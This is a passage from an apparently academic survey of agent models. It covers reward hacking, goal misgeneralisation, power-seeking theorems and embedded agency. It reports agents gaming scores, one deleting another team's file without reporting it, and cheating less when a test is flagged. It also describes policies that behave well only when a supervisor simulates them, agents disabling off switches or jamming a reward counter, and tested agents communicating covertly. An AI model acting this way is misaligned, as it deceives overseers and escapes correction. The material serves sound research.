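The penalty for frequent services is easy to express with a reward machine, but it doesn't do what the designer intended. A newly serviced machine sometimes wears out quickly, and the penalty then falls on a service that it needs. The table compares two policies for a machine that starts Good at node 0:

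| Policy for a Worn machine | Value with the penalty | Value without it | Broken eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service it at once | 86.0 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Run it at nodes 1 and 2, otherwise service it | 86.2 | 91.1 | 100% |

The penalty makes the riskier policy optimal. Each service now leads to about a 3% chance of a breakdown before the next one.

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking: optimising an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, leads to poor results on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of policy π under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

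J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never reduce the true return. The machine's two rewards are hackable, because the policies in the table swap ranks when the penalty is removed.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward does the opposite. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it and the true reward never rank any two sets of rooms in opposite orders, so the two rewards are an unhackable pair.

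Even this proxy becomes hackable if policies can be randomised. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this result. When the set of policies includes all stationary policies, including randomised ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

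The theorem holds because an expected return is a weighted sum of occupancies (discounted visit counts). Unless two rewards rank policies identically, or one of them is constant, some small shift in the occupancies raises one return and lowers the other. If policies can randomise freely, some policy produces that shift. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy. Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies can avoid it, because every reward then forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward that isn't equivalent to it.

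Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that no learner would find. It also treats the two rewards symmetrically, although a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is much less worrying than the opposite. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive". Its own definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a chosen reference policy. Hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the reference policy does.

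### How often AI systems do it

If a reward function is hackable, a bad outcome is possible, but only experiments can show how often it happens. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which tested agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

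Training with reinforcement learning may encourage reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3, which developers turned into R1-Zero through reinforcement learning. It treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers only one family of models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward while smaller models trained on a flawed reward. When cheating began, the true reward levelled off for two models and fell for two others.

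A test may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use if the model recognises it as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and tentative, and it used a single environment.

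These rates measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a trained system pursues its reward or repeats habits that used to earn it. Gui (2026) favours the second explanation in *Coding or Cheating?*. Nearly every coding model Gui tested searched for leaked answers, mostly on hard problems, even though Gui had removed the answers from the environment. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where answers did leak.

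### Why a bound on regret is not a bound on harm

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that harm should not be judged by comparing an agent with an optimal policy, as regret does, because an agent can be far from optimal and still be better than no agent. They propose two other reference values, both calculated with the designer's true reward.

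The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. Calculating it requires an extra set of transition probabilities for the world without the agent. An agent is harmful if its expected return is below V∅. This definition needs a scale of harm because it also covers a robot that knocks over a vase.

The other end of the scale is the orthogonal value, V⊥, which is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the sequence is statistically independent of the true reward, and its probability distribution is the one with the shortest computer program. The true reward counts as random here because the designer has not had time to write it down exactly. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a player who has spent a long time constructing a city in the building game Minecraft. Making every block random would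 destroy the city, which would be a catastrophe for the player but still much better than the worst possible outcome. For a player with a phobia, that might be a city of giant spiders. Only a malicious agent would aim for the worst outcome, and Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that destroy things as a side effect.

An agent with expected return V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

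V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

The threshold moves from the baseline value at η = 0 to the orthogonal value at η = 1. Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid on which a person has been moving towards a good location. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the location already reached and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieved a value of 3.9 would undo half of the benefit, so it would be 0.5-catastrophic.

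Suppose an AI scheduler takes over the machine that wears out and achieves a value of 75, which is 16.7 below the optimum. If the owner would otherwise have run the machine until it broke, the baseline is 69.5 and the scheduler is an improvement. If the owner would have achieved 90, the scheduler does harm, although it is 16.7 below the optimum in both cases.

If an agent's value is guaranteed to be within 20 of the optimum, and the best policy is at least as good as having no agent, then the agent's value can't be more than 20 below the no-agent baseline. But the regret bound doesn't include the gap between V∅ and V⊥, which determines whether a loss of 20 is a broken vase or a ruined city. Marklund and colleagues point out that the reference-policy definition of reward hacking has a similar limitation, because a single threshold cannot separate a slight loss from a disaster.

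The regret theorems also measure regret using R as written. The policy that waits for the service penalty to lapse has no regret under the penalised reward and is only 0.6 below the optimum under the original one, but it is still certain to break the machine eventually. If a breakdown could also injure someone, these figures would not bound the harm, because neither reward includes injuries.

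## Does an agent that fits the model contain the model's parts?

An MDP can describe an agent purely from outside, as something that acts as a reward maximiser would. An agent can fit this description without storing or consulting a reward or a set of transition probabilities. Suppose someone wires a wear sensor to a switch, so that a machine goes in for service whenever the sensor reads Worn. The device follows the optimal policy, worth 91.7 from Good, but it contains no reward, probabilities or plan.

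Theorems about the policy's value apply to the device as well as to a careful human owner. But if the price of a service rises tenfold, the owner can recalculate, while the device keeps following the same policy. To predict behaviour in situations we haven't observed, we need to know what produces it.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition is

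Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′) ≥ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), for every state s and action a

The policy's action must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the Bellman equation by cancelling the terms that don't depend on the action.

A reward of 0 everywhere meets the condition for every policy. There are less trivial solutions too. For the policy that runs a Good machine and services a Worn one, the condition comes down to two inequalities:

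R(Worn) ≥ R(Good)

R(Broken) ≤ 1.28 R(Good) − 0.28 R(Worn)

A reward of 0 for Good, 1 for Worn and −1 for Broken satisfies both. So an owner who services every Worn machine may prefer Worn machines to Good ones, and service them only to avoid a breakdown.

Rewards that depend on the action as well leave even more room. The table compares the machine's original reward with one for an owner who gains nothing from output and only wants to avoid costs:

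| | Output reward | Cost reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running a Good or Worn machine | 10 | 0 |
| Servicing a Good or Worn machine | 0 | −1 |
| Each step with a Broken machine | 0 | −10 |
| Optimal action when Good | run | run |
| Optimal action when Worn | service | service |
| Value of Good | 91.7 | −0.8 |
| Value of Worn | 82.6 | −1.7 |

Someone who watched both owners for a century would see no difference in their policies. But the owners would act differently if they had a third action, retiring the machine, which earns 0 from then on. The first owner would never retire a working machine, because that would give up a value of at least 82.6, while the second would retire it immediately.

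Observing behaviour under more varied conditions can narrow down which rewards might explain it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that receive a bonus for randomness, so their action probabilities show how strongly they favour one action over another. Many rewards still fit a single policy, but an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing the behaviour it produces under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

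All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, an observer can't separate the agent's goals from its planning, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued. The owner who services Worn machines might be a perfect planner who likes output, a perfectly bad planner who hates output and always picks the worst available action, or someone with no preferences who follows the manual. All three would behave the same way. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, since "follows this policy and wants nothing" is hardly longer than a description of the policy. The observer has to assume something about how rational the agent is, because that can't be inferred from the behaviour.

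### Reward as a training signal

We know which reward was used to train a network, but the network doesn't necessarily pursue it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually won't.

The essay is about policy-gradient methods, in which a network tries actions and an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make the better-rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. Reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment, but the trained network may never receive the reward as an input or represent it.

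Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button drives its training, it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened button-seeking. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

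Turner argues that training selects for high reward but selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, so training need not produce an agent that aims at reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet few people organise their lives around it. Convergence theorems do not show that a trained agent will aim at reward either, because they require the agent to try everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

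Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that a system that understands its situation will score higher by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first approach. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent which comes to like the task early might avoid situations where task and reward diverge, and training would then never correct it. Christiano thought this required reward and task to match almost perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave an example where they don't match. When humans rate the answers, a model can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

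The essay refutes the view that reinforcement learning produces reward seekers by definition. It is less reliable as a forecast of how trained agents will behave, particularly language models. These models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it could strengthen. Turner said he had not yet analysed this case.

### When training leaves the goal open

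A well-known experiment with the video game CoinRun showed that a network can learn something other than its training reward. Langosco and colleagues published the experiment in 2022, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes it. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level.

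This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the training feedback was correct. Krakovna and Kramar explain it through the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward that would make the agent's behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. The training data is consistent with both, just as a record of runs and services is consistent with either of the machine's two owners.

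Even the test with the moved coin doesn't show that the network contains a goal of reaching the end, because a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce much the same behaviour. A similar question arises for Gui's coding models, which tend to search for leaked answers, although their training feedback was probably faulty.

### Recovering the transitions from many goals

If an agent can pursue many different goals on request, its behaviour can reveal much more about its environment than about its reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that such an agent's policy approximately determines the environment's transition probabilities.

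They assume a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. They also assume that the agent is deterministic and that, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

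The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a mechanic now repairs Broken machines, so that every state is reachable, and we want to know how often running a Worn machine breaks it. We give the agent this goal, for some number k:

- either start with "run", and then see at most k breakdowns in ten runs of a Worn machine
- or start with "service", and then see more than k breakdowns in ten such runs

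The agent's first action shows which outcome is more likely. With a breakdown rate of 20%, the chance of at most one breakdown is 38% and of at most two is 68%. An optimal agent therefore starts with "service" when k is 0 or 1, and with "run" when k is 2 or more. The switch at two out of ten gives an estimate of 20%. If the true rate were 40%, the switch would come at four.

With longer goals the estimate T̂ becomes more precise:

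|T̂(s, a, s′) − T(s, a, s′)| ≤ √( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where T on the right is short for T(s, a, s′). If δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound puts the 20% breakdown rate within 6 percentage points. Getting within one point takes a depth of about 3,560. Rare events fare worse. For a breakdown rate of 0.1%, the bound at depth 101 is almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the rate itself, so an agent can satisfy the assumptions and be quite wrong about a rare disaster.

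Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal even though its policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound gave no guarantee for it. The estimates were still good on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

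### Information is not a mechanism

This theorem goes further than older "as if" results. Savage's representation theorem shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and maximised expected utility, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the real transition probabilities because they measure success in the real environment.

They show that the policy contains the information, but state that the result doesn't establish how the agent uses it, or whether it plans at all. A lookup table with the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, though no part of it would work as a model. Finding out whether a network has such a part would require examining its internal activity.

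The result also doesn't contradict the finding that rewards are hard to recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the goal when the environment is known, whereas Richens and colleagues choose the goals and infer the environment. An observer who knew neither the goals nor the environment could not use either method.

An optimal policy for one goal reveals far less about the environment than optimal policies for many goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns one optimal deterministic policy for one non-constant reward on states. With S states and A actions, the observer gains exactly S log₂ A bits of information about the environment. For three states and two actions, that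 is 3 bits, which does little to narrow down the environment's twelve independent transition probabilities, each of which could take any value from 0 to 1.

### Chance, hidden states and average performance

Agents often randomise, and many cannot see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that answers each bet by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its answers reveal nothing about the environment.

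The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete the required visits and may succeed without ever noticing. It only needs to get the opening bet right, and for that it needs the true odds. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and might fail if slow success counted for less. Most practical tasks have at least one of these features.

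Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the demand for competence at every goal with a limit on average regret. Regret here is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. If it averages at most d over bets with n tries each, spread evenly over all transitions and thresholds, then for any g between 0 and ½

average error ≤ √((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)) / √n + d(1 + 2g)/(4g) + a term of order 1/n

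With g = ¼, this is about 1.73/√n + 1.5d. For n = 10,000 and d = 2%, the first term contributes 1.7 points and the second 3, for a total of 4.7. Longer goals shrink only the first term, so an agent with some average regret may still be somewhat wrong however long the goals are. The machine's transition table has 18 entries, so an average error of 4.7 points would not rule out an agent that is completely wrong about the one entry for breakdowns.

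### Why low regret requires memory

Belief states are one sufficient form of memory when the state is hidden. Nayebi asks what memory is necessary, again using bets, but now on the observations that follow a fixed series of actions.

Suppose the agent has to bet on whether the machine with invisible wear, from the earlier example, will break within its next ten runs. The chance is 41% if the machine has just been serviced and 56% if it has survived five runs since its service, so the agent should bet on a breakdown only in the second case. An agent without memory has to bet the same way in both cases, and however it bets, its regret averages at least 10% over the two. Any agent that does better must retain some information about the earlier runs.

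The general theorem has the same form. If an agent's memory merges histories that call for opposite and fairly confident bets, its regret cannot fall below a level that depends on how often such histories occur. The owner's counter of runs would be enough memory. Nayebi also compares emotion to the way an agent in shifting conditions must keep track of which conditions apply, but the theorem requires only the tracking.

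Much cannot be recovered even from an agent that bets perfectly. An even-money bet shows only whether the agent's probability is above or below 50%, so it cannot distinguish an agent that thinks a breakdown 60% likely from one that thinks it 90% likely. Offering the bet against lotteries with various known odds fixes this. The hidden transition probabilities may still be impossible to recover, since different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. The agent also need not represent a distinction that no bet tests.

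### Do optimal policies seek power?

The most discussed attempt to draw a prediction about real AI from the formal model is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that in many MDPs, optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid being shut down. It defines the power of a state as the agent's ability to collect reward from that state onward, averaged over a distribution of possible reward functions.

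In these theorems, one action "tends" to be optimal over another if the following holds for any reward on states. When the reward's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the resulting rewards as the other action is.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or go to any of three rooms and stay there, and it maximises its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four options in 24 ways. Switching off is optimal only in the six that give it the 4, so the robot stays on in the other 18. It stays on in most cases because three of the four options are rooms, and the argument doesn't assume that it has a survival instinct.

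Turner and colleagues generalise the counting. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled, the first action tends to be optimal at every discount factor, subject to some conditions on how the futures overlap. Such exact copies are rare, but they also prove a more widely applicable theorem, that agents maximising average reward tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities. In Pac-Man, where death leads to a single final screen, staying alive is optimal for most shuffled rewards, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

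These theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully visible MDPs with rewards on states. They give equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards among states, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. A designer who gives "off" the highest reward gets a robot that switches off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a reward without bad incentives may be hard to write. They also say they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking policy takes power away from others, which is what people mostly worry about.

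The argument does not need to assume optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces that assumption with retargetability, which means that changing some parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's choices from one set of outcomes to another. Many kinds of decision-making have this property, including some that involve learning and are far from optimal, so a system need not contain a planner for the argument to apply. But the conclusion is still only about most parameter settings, and the one a trained system has may be an exception.

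Krakovna and Kramar try to connect the theorem to that one system. Their trained agent meets a new state in which it can shut down or carry on. The training data don't constrain rewards in states the agent never visited, so shuffling those rewards gives a goal that is still in the training-compatible set. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, and γ is high enough, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each shuffled family favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the bound is 75%, as it was for the robot and its rooms.

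To turn this fraction into a probability, they assume that:

- training gives the agent a goal, which works like a reward function
- this goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set
- states and actions are finite in number, and all rewards are at least 0
- the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it saw in training

The machine's cost reward shows how much the sign of the rewards matters. It contains only losses, so an owner with this reward retires the machine at the first opportunity, despite behaving identically until then to an owner with the output reward. The random draw is harder to defend, because it treats what the agent learned as irrelevant to what it values in the new state. People train networks because lessons from familiar situations carry over to new ones. If practice with ordinary shutdown requests makes a network more likely to accept unfamiliar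 ones, the shuffled rewards are no longer equally likely, and the 75% figure doesn't follow.

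## What is lost when the agent is modelled as separate from its world?

In an MDP, the world affects the agent only through the state it sees and the reward it receives, and the agent affects the world only through its choice from A. Physical agents have many other connections to their surroundings. Suppose a program schedules the services of the machine that wears out, and that it runs on a computer in the same workshop. The model with three conditions and two actions omits at least five things:

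- **Changes to the agent.** A power surge or an engineer may alter the program's code or memory, but no transition in T can alter π.
- **Changes to the reward channel.** Someone may tamper with the counter that reports the machine's output.
- **The cost of computation.** The computer uses time and electricity, whereas the machine in the model stands still until the agent has chosen.
- **Copies.** The workshop next door may run the same program, which will make the same choices there.
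- **Effects outside A.** The computer gives off heat and sends data over a network, and neither is "run" or "service".

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that an evaluation treated as isolated were communicating with one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of a joint inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. A model that gave each agent a separate tuple, with no channel to the others, would have described them incorrectly.

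A model that ignores even one step of computation can overstate an agent's value. If the computer needs one idle step to work out its policy, the value of a Good machine falls from 91.7 to 82.6. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* accounts for this by assigning a value V(l, M, E) to a program l that runs on hardware M in environment E. If the program is slow, its value depends only on the actions it has time to take.

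### Adding the missing parts to the state

A natural reply is that a larger state space can include whatever the modeller left out. For the output counter, this works well. Suppose the reward is the number on the counter, and the scheduler has a third action, which jams the counter so that it shows 10 at every later step. Jamming takes one step, earns nothing during that step and works in any condition. The new state, Jammed, is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and the optimal policy changes completely:

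| State | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Good | run | 97.0 |
| Worn | run | 93.6 |
| Broken | jam the counter | 90 |

Servicing a Worn machine would now be worth only 87.3, so the scheduler runs the machine until it breaks and then jams the counter. The two-action model could not have predicted this.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the same problem in *Embedded Agency*, for an agent whose programmers press a button when they like what it does. The agent gets more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. One remedy, which they credit to Daniel Dewey, is for the agent to judge its plans by a fixed function of their predicted outcomes instead of predicting the reward signal. If R depends on the machine's real output, jamming the counter earns no reward and servicing is optimal again. But someone still has to write that function, and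 if it refers to what people want, the agent may find it easiest to change what they want.

The state can also include damage to the agent. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of causing a fault, after which the scheduler always chooses "run". Pairing each condition with "intact" or "faulty" gives six states, and the modeller has to remove "service" from the actions available in the faulty ones. The value of the servicing policy falls only from 91.7 to 89.7, but the machine is now certain to break eventually. The earlier proof that it never breaks no longer applies, because it assumed that the scheduler would keep following π. The zeros in T, which the proof also relied on, are all still correct.

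Each addition makes the model larger and requires the modeller to know new probabilities, such as how often each kind of fault occurs. A scheduler with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

The modeller can also put only part of the agent into the state. If the state contains the agent's entire program, it already determines the next action (or its probabilities), so there is no choice left to model and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. To ask which policy is best, the modeller has to keep the rule that chooses actions outside the state, which means nothing in the model can damage that rule.

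### When the chosen action is not the one carried out

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, leave the policy outside the world but let something come between its choice and the result. Their modified-action MDP is the tuple

(S, A, T, P_A, R, γ)

where P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is just π(a | s). The new function can represent a worn actuator, a shield or a supervisor who reads the agent's whole program before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the same model as a causal graph, in which the decision affects the next state only through a separate variable for the possibly overridden action.

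If an override depends only on the state and on the action the policy prescribes there, the modeller can treat it as part of the transition function T. A supervisor whose override depends on what the policy would do in other states can't be modelled this way, because T takes only the current state and action as inputs.

In an ordinary MDP, searching directly for the policy with the most reward and solving the Bellman equation lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt show that this is no longer true when actions can be overridden. In their main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the other option. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated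 agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| An honest policy, for comparison | real | completes | completes | 1.8 |

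Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning updates as if the agent will always be able to carry out its best next action, so it finds the optimal policy for a world without a supervisor and gets caught every time. Empirical Sarsa bases its update on the actions actually carried out, so it learns to avoid the supervised task. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the reward they earn, and found one that behaves well only when simulated. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's result arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

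Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In two other environments, Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank whisky that would make its later actions erratic, while evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as a state transition and the off switch as a modification of the action, but must know in advance which interventions the agent should try to avoid.

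### AIXI, an agent outside its world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, takes the separation to its extreme. It doesn't need to know T or to see a Markov state. At each step k it outputs an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Its hypotheses are all the programs q that might be producing these observations and rewards on a fixed universal computer.

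A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI discards every program that would have replied differently to its past actions. It then looks ahead to a final step m and chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each operator show what it ranges over. The last sum adds the weights of the programs that would output exactly the replies o₁, r₁ to oₘ, rₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. The other sums average over possible replies, and each maximum picks the best action at a later step.

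*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that AIXI's predictions approach the true probabilities whenever those are computable. In the simpler case of passive prediction, the total expected squared error over an infinite run is at most about 0.35K plus a constant, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the true distribution.

The guarantees about AIXI's actions are weaker. No agent can approach the best possible average reward in every computable environment, because in some environments an early mistake permanently lowers the average reward the agent can reach. However, no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and better in some.

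AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all programs, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation exactly, so none of these hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. The formula also takes a maximum over actions at every later step. AIXI therefore plans as if it will keep choosing the best action until the final step, m, and cannot consider that someone might rewrite it before then.

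Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its world, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

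### Choosing from the inside

The transition function T lists the consequences of every action, including those the agent never takes. An embedded agent has no such table, because its own action is one more fact about the world that it might deduce. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can go wrong.

An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so yields more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

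1. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5.
2. P would then be true. Its first half is correct, and its second half counts as true in logic because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any P for which this can be proved is itself provable.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the expected result of an action the agent is certain it won't take is 0/0, which is undefined.

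Occasional random actions give the agent some data, but the data may mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but would not be hired if its policy were to steal.

Copies raise a similar problem. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An MDP would treat the other program as part of the environment, with a fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 1 + 4p, so defecting is always better. But identical programs in identical situations do the same thing, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should choose as if it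 controlled its copy too.

An agent that can improve itself also has to decide whether to trust a more capable successor whose choices it can't predict in detail. The parts of an agent may have different aims. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a search for something that makes pizza finds an optimiser that aims to knead dough. An MDP represents the agent as a single rule, π, with no parts that could conflict.

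### Realizability

Theorems about learning usually assume realizability, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the true world with a probability above zero. AIXI meets this assumption in any computable world because there is no limit on the hypotheses it can hold.

An agent that is part of its world generally can't hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include the agent, and therefore itself, in full detail. If the agent has n bits of memory and the rest of its world has m bits, the whole world has 2ᵐ times as many possible configurations as the agent's memory, so the agent cannot have a different record for each one. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent might still know the right laws of physics and the starting conditions, since these could be short. But it would be unable to work out most of their consequences, whereas standard Bayesian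 theory assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply.

When the truth is not among the hypotheses an agent considers, its beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A lead of 12 heads makes the agent more than 99% sure of 60%, and a lead of 12 tails makes it just as sure of 40%. Because the coin is fair, both leads will keep recurring forever.

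One guarantee holds even without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent's total prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, exceeds that of any of its hypotheses by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting probability. For a hypothesis that started at 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 10 bits. But even the best hypothesis may predict poorly, and good prediction doesn't guarantee good action. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

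### Agents that predict themselves

An obvious way to make AIXI less separate from its world is to let it predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this version joint AIXI. Its actions come from a calculation that none of its hypotheses can perform, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what happens if an adversary picks the actions.

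The test world gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the world's full sequence of responses falls to 0. For ordinary AIXI, this probability stays above a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward copies the action, and that hypothesis keeps its weight. Joint AIXI weighs hypotheses partly by how well they predict the actions, so some action sequences can stop it from learning even this simple rule.

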